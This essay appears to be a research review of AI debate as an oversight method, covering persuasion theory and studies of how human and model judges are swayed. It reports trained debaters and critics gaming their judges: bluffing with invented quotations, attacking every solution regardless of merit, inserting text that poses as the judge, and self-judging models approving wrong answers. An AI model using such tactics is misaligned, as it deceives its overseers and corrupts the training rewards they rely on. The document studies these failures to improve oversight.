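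Distraction is likely to hurt the correct side more than the other side. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) found that distraction made strong messages less persuasive by disrupting favourable thoughts, and weak messages more persuasive by disrupting objections. If the correct side usually has the better arguments, a distracted judge will undervalue them and miss the flaws in the other side's case.

Some presentation features may sway judges by changing how much they think. Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker (1981) found that rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of involved ones. Debate judges are closer to the involved listeners, so they may evaluate a speech less well when it is full of rhetorical questions.

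Petty and Cacioppo expected opinions formed on the central route to last longer. This is the theories' best-known practical lesson, but it is less useful in debate than in advertising. A debate judge gives a verdict immediately, and training rewards the debater for that verdict even if the judge would have changed it a week later.

### Facts or style in AI persuasion

Large experiments with chatbots now show what persuades people in conversation. They resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody argues against the AI.

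In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, using two experiments with 2,193 American adults and changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, told participants that it was trying to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It fell substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In participants' explanations, larger changes of mind were also associated more with factual arguments than with rapport, stories or empathy.

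The AI persuaded conspiracy believers mostly with facts, although they were supposed to be hard to reach with evidence because many psychologists attribute conspiracy beliefs to motives other than accuracy. It helped that the AI was arguing for the true side and had plenty of facts to use.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a wider range of strategies on the political opinions of 76,977 British participants. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique based on listening and sharing experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, although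 the correlation across strategies is uncertain (r = 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99).

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Truth was evidently not what made their claims work.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who included champion debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to replies of about 55 words at a human typing speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims.

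The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with participants' sense that it had lied (r = 0.05), and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones. The models used fewer hedges than people but also fewer boosters (words that express certainty), and adjusting for such wording didn't reduce their lead in persuasion. An earlier study, however, had traced a model's advantage partly to words of conviction.

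This limit cut replies by about four-fifths, while Costello and colleagues only halved them, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Half-length replies may still have room for the best counterevidence. A debate could probably shorten speeches somewhat without losing much, but a very tight limit would remove evidence along with padding.

These results favour evidence over style, but they don't show that people took the central route. In an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984), listeners with little at stake were more persuaded when they heard more arguments, almost regardless of the arguments' quality. A long list of facts may work in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues say their 2026 data can't distinguish this from the possibility that either each claim persuades a little on its merits or a longer list is more likely to include a claim that suits the listener.

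Persuasion based on cues should fade faster than persuasion based on reasons. After five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so at least as large a share of the models' effect remained. This is mild evidence that people had not merely been impressed by the quantity of facts.

I think participants most likely understood the claims but had no way to check them, which is also the position of a debate judge who can't read the story.

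Without an opponent or a quote check, training on verdicts would reward debaters for packing in claims whether or not they were true.

### Do the theories apply to model judges?

The theories describe the person being persuaded, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out. A persuader's technique doesn't determine which route the listener takes. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that language models relied mostly on logic and evidence, while people leaned towards emotion, social testimony and social pressure. But a model's evidence can still work as a cue if the reader is impressed by the amount.

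When the judge is a model, ability corresponds fairly clearly to its knowledge and reasoning. Research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* found that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, as the theories suggest. But Hwang and colleagues found that larger judges were no more resistant to persuasive phrases in wrong maths solutions, and that reasoning step by step tended to make a judge easier to sway.

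Motivation has no obvious counterpart in AI judges. People use shortcuts to save effort, but a model that answers without a reasoning step does about the same computation per word whatever the stakes. Telling the model that the verdict matters may change its answer because the prompt is different, but that doesn't show it was saving effort before.

Human and AI judges differ most sharply in Lee and colleagues' tests of hedging. Having a reference answer kept people from being swayed by hedging, as the theories predict for judges who can check, but it did not protect GPT-4o. The model's response to hedging looks more like a learned association between wording and quality than a fallback it uses when it cannot check.

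For now, the theories describe some similar behaviour in model judges but do not explain it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* calls for experiments that compare models and people as persuaders while varying which route the listener takes. An experimenter could rerun the exam design with a model as the listener, varying the soundness of the argument, the cue and the amount of reasoning allowed. If the theories apply, more reasoning should increase the effect of soundness and reduce the effect of the cue, both measured in log-odds.

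## Do expertise, access to the source and time protect a judge?

Persuasion theory predicts that judges will be swayed less by presentation if they have the skill, evidence and time to weigh an argument. Skilled judges are right more often, and a good critic can make a weak judge right more often too. But most experiments measured only overall accuracy. The few that tested whether one of these protections reduces the effect of a presentation feature found that it helped little or unevenly. Strong prior beliefs can make style matter less, but only because they make the arguments matter less too.

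### Skilled people

Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck, because the researchers picked out the best two afterwards. If the two judged 18 debates each, someone with an 84% chance of being right would match either record about 4% of the time. The 154 debates are enough for only eight or nine judges with 18 each, so two perfect records would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The two therefore probably did have more skill than the rest.

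It's less clear that style swayed them less. The researchers tagged 38% of the wrong verdicts for overlooking a clear argument from the correct side, 29% for following a false intuition and 17% for misreading the question. They tagged only 13% for relying on superficial behaviour, and fewer for falling for rhetoric. A careful reader could avoid most of these mistakes and still lean towards the more polished speech when a question was close. The experiment measured overall accuracy and didn't vary presentation.

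Liu and colleagues tested whether expertise protects judges from the effects of presentation. They had judges rate their own experience with judging debates, taking part in debates, detective stories, and the particular manipulation in the debate they had read. None of the four kinds of experience protected judges consistently. Judges who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% against 58%), but that result only just reached significance (p = .048) and may be chance, given the number of comparisons.

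The reported odds ratio for familiarity with the manipulation is 1.00, meaning no effect, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.14. If that is the ratio for each point on a seven-point scale, as it was for confidence, the interval still allows a large effect in either direction. Over the six steps from least to most familiar, 0.87 would cut the odds of following the manipulated side by more than half, and 1.14 would more than double them. Self-ratings are also a poor measure of skill. A better test would show rewritten debates to judges with a strong record on earlier ones.

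### Stronger model judges

Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to three judge models. The more capable judges were more accurate whether the debaters were weak or strong, and their verdicts separated good debaters from bad ones more sharply. But this too is a result about overall accuracy.

Larger AI judges don't always resist presentation better than small ones. They were less swayed by hedging, but no less swayed by the persuasive phrases in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B judged debates about Covid and climate change, and GPT-4o's accuracy depended more than Qwen's on whether the correct side spoke first. Qwen also responded equally to strong and weak consultants. A weak judge can look resistant to presentation because it responds to little of what it reads.

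### A critic who knows better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge saw the full text of a programming or logic problem and of a solution that a stronger model, the proposer, had written. A critic using the same strong model then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. This is a looser form of debate, because the critic can side with the proposer. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

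Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which brought the total to eight pairings. The scores in the table are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 0.38. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself, with consultancy listed first and debate second.

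| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Judge checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% → 98% |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | not reported |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | not reported |
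| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% → 31% |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | not reported |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% → 53% |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in the first five rows. From the code and logic pairings, the researchers conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge verifies the criticism instead of summarizing it as testimony, as failing judges do. In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at judging solutions, within the margin of error, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken.

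The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks. In all five pairings, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the data can't show which one matters. The review also counted checking only in correct verdicts. This matters, for example, in the larger Qwen pairing, where the judge checked the code in 98% of its correct verdicts, but its recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop probably comes from difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on hard questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly just agreeing with a better-informed critic.

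The maths rows are the most relevant to presentation. All three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than when they saw the solution alone, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the defence led judges to agree with wrong answers. Debate undid most of this harm in the gpt-oss pairing, but the judge's score of 0.746 was no better than the 0.750 it got with the solution alone. Because a defence adds reasons as well as polish, these results don't isolate the effect of style.

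Julian Michael, who led the human debate experiment, objected in a comment that macro-F1 favours protocols whose judges split their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with a measure on which random guessing scores zero, and all five gains remained significant. Some of the gains in plain accuracy were small, such as 2.5 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing on maths. Michael also said that leaving the critic free to agree makes the setup closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate.

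### Judges who can check for themselves

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a claim about an expert's opinion sways AI judges that can check the evidence themselves. The judges decided whether another AI agent had completed a task, and could run code, query databases and open files to find out. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts from each judge, then ran the judge again with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

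This false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, across four judges and five sets of tasks. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, but still marked the work as failed. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge similarly investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. Smaller judges also invented support for the note or stopped investigating too early.

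The note had the most effect when it stated that a fault was present, and much less when it only asked the judge to look for one. A note with the word "definitely" moved the judge more than one with "might", and a note attributed to a domain expert moved it more than one attributed to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a neutral sentence of the same length. In this setting, authority and confidence worked by strengthening a claim. Even a note from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

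Some deference to an expert is reasonable, so the note isn't purely a matter of presentation, but the judges had better evidence in front of them. Brown and colleagues attribute every reversal to the note, though a few verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun without it. They also found that the Claude judges reversed more often when they investigated for longer. This doesn't show that investigating does harm, because difficult cases take longer and are easier to get wrong. A debate judge might trust a debater less than a supposedly neutral expert, since the debater obviously wants to win.

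A small experiment from 2026 suggests that a little checking can be worse than none. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, with access to descriptions of the countries that the judge couldn't see. The judge could ask another model, which had the descriptions, whether they supported a particular claim. Each row covers 318 debates, except the last, which covers 39.

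| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong side won, 70B judge | Wrong side won, 8B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge usually went wrong because the checking model rejected something true. For example, the checking model answered no when asked whether a country had paid a penalty "without dispute", because the description mentioned the payment but didn't mention a dispute. A better checker would fix this. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the wrong side and then gave that side the win. Verified quotes can mislead a judge in the same way. The experiment measured only who won, so it can't show whether checking made either judge less sensitive to style.

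### The passage and the clock

Short debates also didn't help people who had access to the source. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some workers saw only the story. Others also saw short extracts supporting each answer, or the extracts plus an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer. The largest group of questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments.

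More time made almost no difference. In pilot rounds the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy was slightly lower at 120 than at 90. In the main experiment, half the workers who saw arguments finished within 57 seconds, and those who spent longer were no more accurate.

Workers seemed to favour longer arguments even with the story open. They chose an argument's answer 1.2 points more often for each extra ten words it contained (p = .001), although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average. The study had no group that saw the arguments without the story, so it can't show whether access to the story weakened this preference. The longer arguments may also have been better.

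Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) wondered whether the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they added counter-arguments, chose the best 16 of 32 paid judges and allowed five minutes for each judgment. After the counter-arguments, judges who committed to an answer were right 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without, a difference that wasn't significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to reward abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, both figures were 83%. Arguments made judges confidently wrong slightly more often under the first scoring rule, but not under the second. Rewarding judges for abstaining when unsure may protect them more than giving them extra time.

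Longer debates haven't clearly helped either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiments the critic's first statement accounted for nearly all the gain. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had stopped after a single round in 25% of the wrong verdicts, and they recommend requiring another round. But they tagged only the wrong verdicts, so the figure can't show that stopping early made a mistake more likely.

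None of these experiments varied an argument's style under different time limits, and unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out a style effect. The evidence that time pressure matters is indirect and comes from the persuasion experiments with distracted listeners and with adults under cognitive load. A direct test would use the same debates under two time limits, with one side rewritten in a different style.

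### Judges who already have an opinion

Model judges often know something about the question, and that knowledge can outweigh the argument. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive short texts were on a scale from 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 but gave the same sentence with "cannot" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither offers any evidence. Models also scored bare assertions they agreed with higher than well-crafted arguments for the opposite view, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. In 88% of the failures they studied, the model noted that evidence was missing and gave a high score anyway.

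To test whether a model rewards only truth, as a debate judge should, Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model on about a thousand documents praising an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. Its score for the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training another copy on criticism had the reverse effect. There are no facts about Anvik for the model to track, so the change must come from the documents.

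The effect also appeared in debate judging. Two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, and the judges scored the one defending the true claim higher, by 2.2 points for Gemma 2 9B and 0.4 for OLMo 3 7B. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning raised its gap to 2.9. Most of these models are small or old, so the size of the effect in current judges is uncertain. The experiments concern the judge's beliefs and didn't also vary style.

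A strong belief should still shrink the effect of style, but it can also make the judge less accurate. Suppose the arguments alone would make a judge right 70% of the time, and polish shifts the log-odds by 0.35, about what Liu and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the judge has prior opinions that shift the log-odds by 3 but are right on only half the questions.

| | No prior opinion | Strong opinion, right | Strong opinion, wrong | Strong opinions, average |
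| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| Verdict shift from polish | 7.3 points | 0.7 points | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |

The opinionated judge looks nearly four times as resistant to polish, but it gives polish the same weight and is right much less often. Its opinions would raise its accuracy above 70% only if they were right on more than about 68% of questions. Studies that compare judges should therefore report accuracy alongside the verdict shift, because a small shift can come from stubbornness as well as good judgment.

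Debate experiments have mostly avoided this problem by using fictional stories, so it is still unclear how well an opponent can correct a judge who firmly believes something false.

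## What do debaters do when they are optimised to win?

Debaters optimised to win do more of whatever persuades the judge. When two equally capable debaters could quote from a story the judge couldn't see, they mostly used more evidence, and judges became more accurate. When a critic attacked solutions in front of a weaker judge, it also bluffed, quibbled and used emphatic language. Word limits have reduced these tactics so far, but only with the models and judges that researchers have tried.

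### How selection enlarges a small bias

Choosing the best of many drafts can turn a slight preference into a common habit. Suppose a debater writes 16 equally good drafts of a speech, and on average 5% of its drafts open with "the text leaves no doubt". If the model choosing among them even slightly favours that phrase, it will pick a draft with the phrase whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of the 16 has it is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, so the phrase will open about 56% of the chosen speeches. Real drafts also differ in quality, so a slight preference decides only the close calls and the habit spreads more slowly. But training repeats the selection many times, and each round starts from the habits that the previous round produced.

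Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this kind of growth on programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself, without running them. The judge's approval rate was about 47% for programs picked at random, and their true success rate was 27%. For the program the judge liked best out of 16, approval rose to about 88% but success only to 29%. The gap between approval and success grew from 20 points to 59. It still reached 38 points with a judge almost five times larger.

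### Why persuasion helped debate and hurt consultancy

Khan and colleagues found a more hopeful result when the judge heard both sides. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using best-of-N and critique-and-refinement, and ran a tournament between them. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. Judges were more accurate when the debater's rating was higher, including judge models whose preferences had not guided the selection. With consultants, by contrast, judges were less accurate the more often the consultant won.

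A little arithmetic shows why the two protocols can diverge. If a consultant convinces the judge a share c of the time when it is right and a share w when it is wrong, and each case is equally common, then

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w)/2.

Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 50% of the time when arguing for a wrong one. If it argues for each equally often, both its win rate and the judge's accuracy are 65%. If optimisation raises the two persuasion rates to 95% and 85%, the consultant's win rate rises to 90% but the judge's accuracy drops to 55%. In a debate between two copies of one model, gains that both sides share largely cancel out, so accuracy depends on which side gains more. The correct side gained more in Khan and colleagues' debates. Among consultants, those arguing for wrong answers gained more, perhaps because chat training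 had already made the models good at defending true answers and left more room to improve at defending false ones.

The stronger debaters also used more verified quotes and fewer invented ones, which suggests that selection favoured evidence as well as style. However, the best predictor of a debater's rating was the underlying model, so part of the link between rating and accuracy comes from comparing better models with worse ones. Within GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness stopped improving at about best-of-16, though the best-of-32 version also used more random sampling. The decline in consultancy may be exaggerated too, because the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

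In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) optimised the debaters' instructions instead of their speeches. They started with 35 instructions in seven families, including logic, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, they kept the half of each family that won most debates, and a model wrote variations on the survivors. In a test with only ten questions, ratings and accuracy were strongly correlated (r = 0.89). The researchers also selected one family for losing, which probably strengthened the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, logic led early, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone.

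### Training two debaters against each other

Unlike best-of-N, which selects from what a model already writes, training changes what the model writes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B on debates between copies of itself, rewarding each speech according to the judge's resulting confidence in that side. The questions came from the same reading test that Khan and colleagues used. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers first adjusted using human verdicts because the original version agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained.

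Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, winning about 50% of verdicts, up from 36%, but judge accuracy did not improve.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that figure is noisy, and 98% of the material quoted in its second speech repeated the first. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, then judged the speeches. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had probably learned tricks that worked specifically on the original judge.

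A judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% with a full debate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing evidence for both answers side by side, rather than from rebuttal. This makes it less likely that debaters were exposing each other's empty rhetoric, though an unsupported claim may still look weaker next to a well-supported one.

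### More convincing without an opponent

Zhou's training experiment had no opponent. A model answered school maths questions, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than before and neatly set out, but contained arithmetic errors, so removing padding or formatting would not have helped.

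After training, judges other than the one used in training also accepted more wrong answers. A Llama judge accepted 48% of wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, and a Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%. Approval exceeded accuracy by 74 points, partly because Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason, the gap was 9 to 13 points.

On these questions, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but a judge that had to write down its own answer before comparing accepted 1.2%. This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem, and debate is meant for cases where it can't. Writing an answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse on the programming problems, and a judge without access to the story has no independent answer to write down.

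### Training a critic

The 2026 training experiments use a proposer and a critic, as Elasky and colleagues did, but reward the critic whenever the judge rejects the solution. The researchers mainly want to know whether the proposer's solutions improve.

Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on competition maths. With a weak judge, the proposer's accuracy kept rising and ended above that of a proposer trained without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first approved the solution and then condemned it in the closing turn, exploiting the last word. A stronger judge was swayed more slowly. The study used one training run for each set-up.

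*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a team at Google DeepMind, used harder problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, was the judge. In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, and the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. The team then limited critics to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised them for going over.

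| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy of the proposer's solutions |
| --- | --- |
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critic's short argument | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. The gain was only two points, and it rests on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. The team gives a 99.9% probability that debate was better, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

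The difference after accuracy peaks matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy stayed near its highest level when there was a critic. Someone training a model on questions without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method whose accuracy doesn't decline afterwards is much safer to use.

The two experiments had different results on whether debate training makes the judge easier to fool. The DeepMind team attributes the difference mostly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its maths problems before training, so they had to cut its reasoning short to leave room for improvement. The tight word limit may matter just as much, since the DeepMind critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit.

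### What the players learned to write

The DeepMind proposer trained without a critic learned a crude way to influence the judge, which was to add commentary to its solutions that posed as the judge or as an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

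The proposer that faced a critic did not develop this behaviour. The critic mainly learned to point out steps the solution had skipped and to quibble over ambiguities in the problem's wording. Its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, the reward had overridden those instructions and the critic rarely conceded. A critic instructed to attack from the start ended up behaving the same way.

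At the 150-word limit, the critic also began to use bold type and emphatic language, and it sometimes dominated the debate. Researchers had added such features to arguments by hand in the experiments with judges described earlier, but here the critic adopted them because they helped it win.

The team also tried a weaker judge, with its reasoning switched off and its answers limited to 50 words. The critic relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. When allowed to reply, the proposer used capital letters and made accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than before, and the solutions were nearly as accurate as they had been with the stronger judge and a critic but no reply.

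### Does the critic itself need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to find out how much each player's optimisation contributes. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. The group could then calculate what any amount of selection would choose without generating more text. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

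(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being picked with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. With the ranking reversed, the same formula applies to picking the critique that hurts a solution most.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. On visual puzzles, however, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the drop in correctness on programming and also improved results on formal mathematical proofs, but selecting the strongest critiques was barely better than using ordinary ones. A reply from the proposer helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

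In one of the group's examples, a better critic wins with a bad argument. The problem asks how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a branching path. Both critics discussed a small case in which the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more on average, so the answer is five. The proposed program's formula gives six. The weaker critique worked through this case, wrongly agreed with six, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. The stronger critique miscalculated the answer as four, which led the judge to the right verdict, with zero confidence in the program.

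The DeepMind team disagrees about training the critic. Its early runs with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and it infers that the two players need to learn together. Arcadia's result is too uncertain to overturn that. It covers 28 questions, mostly chosen because the model usually failed them, and its estimates become noisier as selection on the critic increases. Its critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised false objections before finding a real one. Both findings may be right if the critic has to adapt only once the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one, since best-of-10 may be too weak to produce such a proposer.

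### Does a dishonest critic matter if the solutions improve?

The post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that the critic's honesty matters little, because developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic can even lie without making the protocol fail. Like a lawyer, it argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and a solution that survives such an attack is more likely to be sound.

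A numerical example shows how this can work. Suppose 70% of the proposer's solutions are right.

| Critic | Judge accepts right solutions | Judge accepts wrong solutions | Judge accuracy | Extra reward for being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 90% | 40% | 81% | 50 points |
| Harsh | 30% | 5% | 50% | 25 points |
| Wins every time | 0% | 0% | 30% | none |

With the harsh critic, the judge is no more accurate than a coin toss, but a right solution still earns six times as much reward as a wrong one. Training can therefore keep improving the proposer, as it did in Wells and colleagues' experiment. If the critic wins every time, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, which fits the collapse the DeepMind team saw without word limits.

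The critic is still a worry because the same model plays both proposer and critic in the DeepMind experiment, so discarding the critic's text doesn't discard what the model learned by writing it. The team itself argues for debate on the grounds that rewarding bad behaviour in training could make a model misbehave more generally. The critic's bluffs didn't appear in the proposer's solutions, which is somewhat reassuring, but the team examined only maths.

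The argument also depends on confirming that solutions are improving. Competition maths has an answer key, but judgements about research or policy do not, and the paper warns that persuasion may be harder to tell from sound reasoning there. Debate could also be used to check answers from a model already in use. The verdict itself would then matter, and the check would fail if a critic got correct answers rejected.

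### Will limits on the players hold for stronger models?

The three word limits gave similar accuracy, so the exact limit doesn't matter much within that range. But the DeepMind team thinks a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it, and suspects that strong optimisation against any fixed judge will eventually expose a weakness. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, and the judge may then accept a flawed solution.

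Honest critics were already struggling to persuade the judge. In a separate test, a critic trained with the answer key learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too noisy or too hard to persuade.

A limit on length also does not prevent short deceptions. Zhou's model became more convincing with shorter wrong answers, and the DeepMind critic invented quotations within its word limit when the judge was weak. Deceptions may transfer between judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a small model trained against one judge also learned to fool GPT-4.1, a stronger judge that had no part in its training.

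Another DeepMind result suggests that models can learn such tricks from a few problems and use them on others. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, models rewarded by the answer key did much worse on new problems, but models rewarded by the judge lost much less of their reward. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

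Weakening the judge is the closest test so far of stronger debaters, because it also widens the gap between judge and debaters. The weaker judge became unreliable faster, even with a critic present. Adding the proposer's reply slowed the decline to about the standard judge's rate, though reliability started lower.

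## How large are these effects beside the accuracy that debate adds?

The manipulations in the detective debates moved human judges, on average, by between half and all of debate's advantage over consultancy, measured in log-odds. For model judges, debate adds more accuracy in some settings and none in others, and a few presentation effects are larger than any gain from debate. These comparisons are rough, because no experiment appears to have measured both a presentation effect and debate's advantage over consultancy on the same questions.

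### What debate adds for human judges

Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant (p = .04). The limit on text per round was the same under both protocols, because a consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, since the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of people arguing changed in that time.

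Their ten-point gap depended on consultants who lied well. Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate did not improve accuracy. GPT-4 lied so badly as a consultant that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

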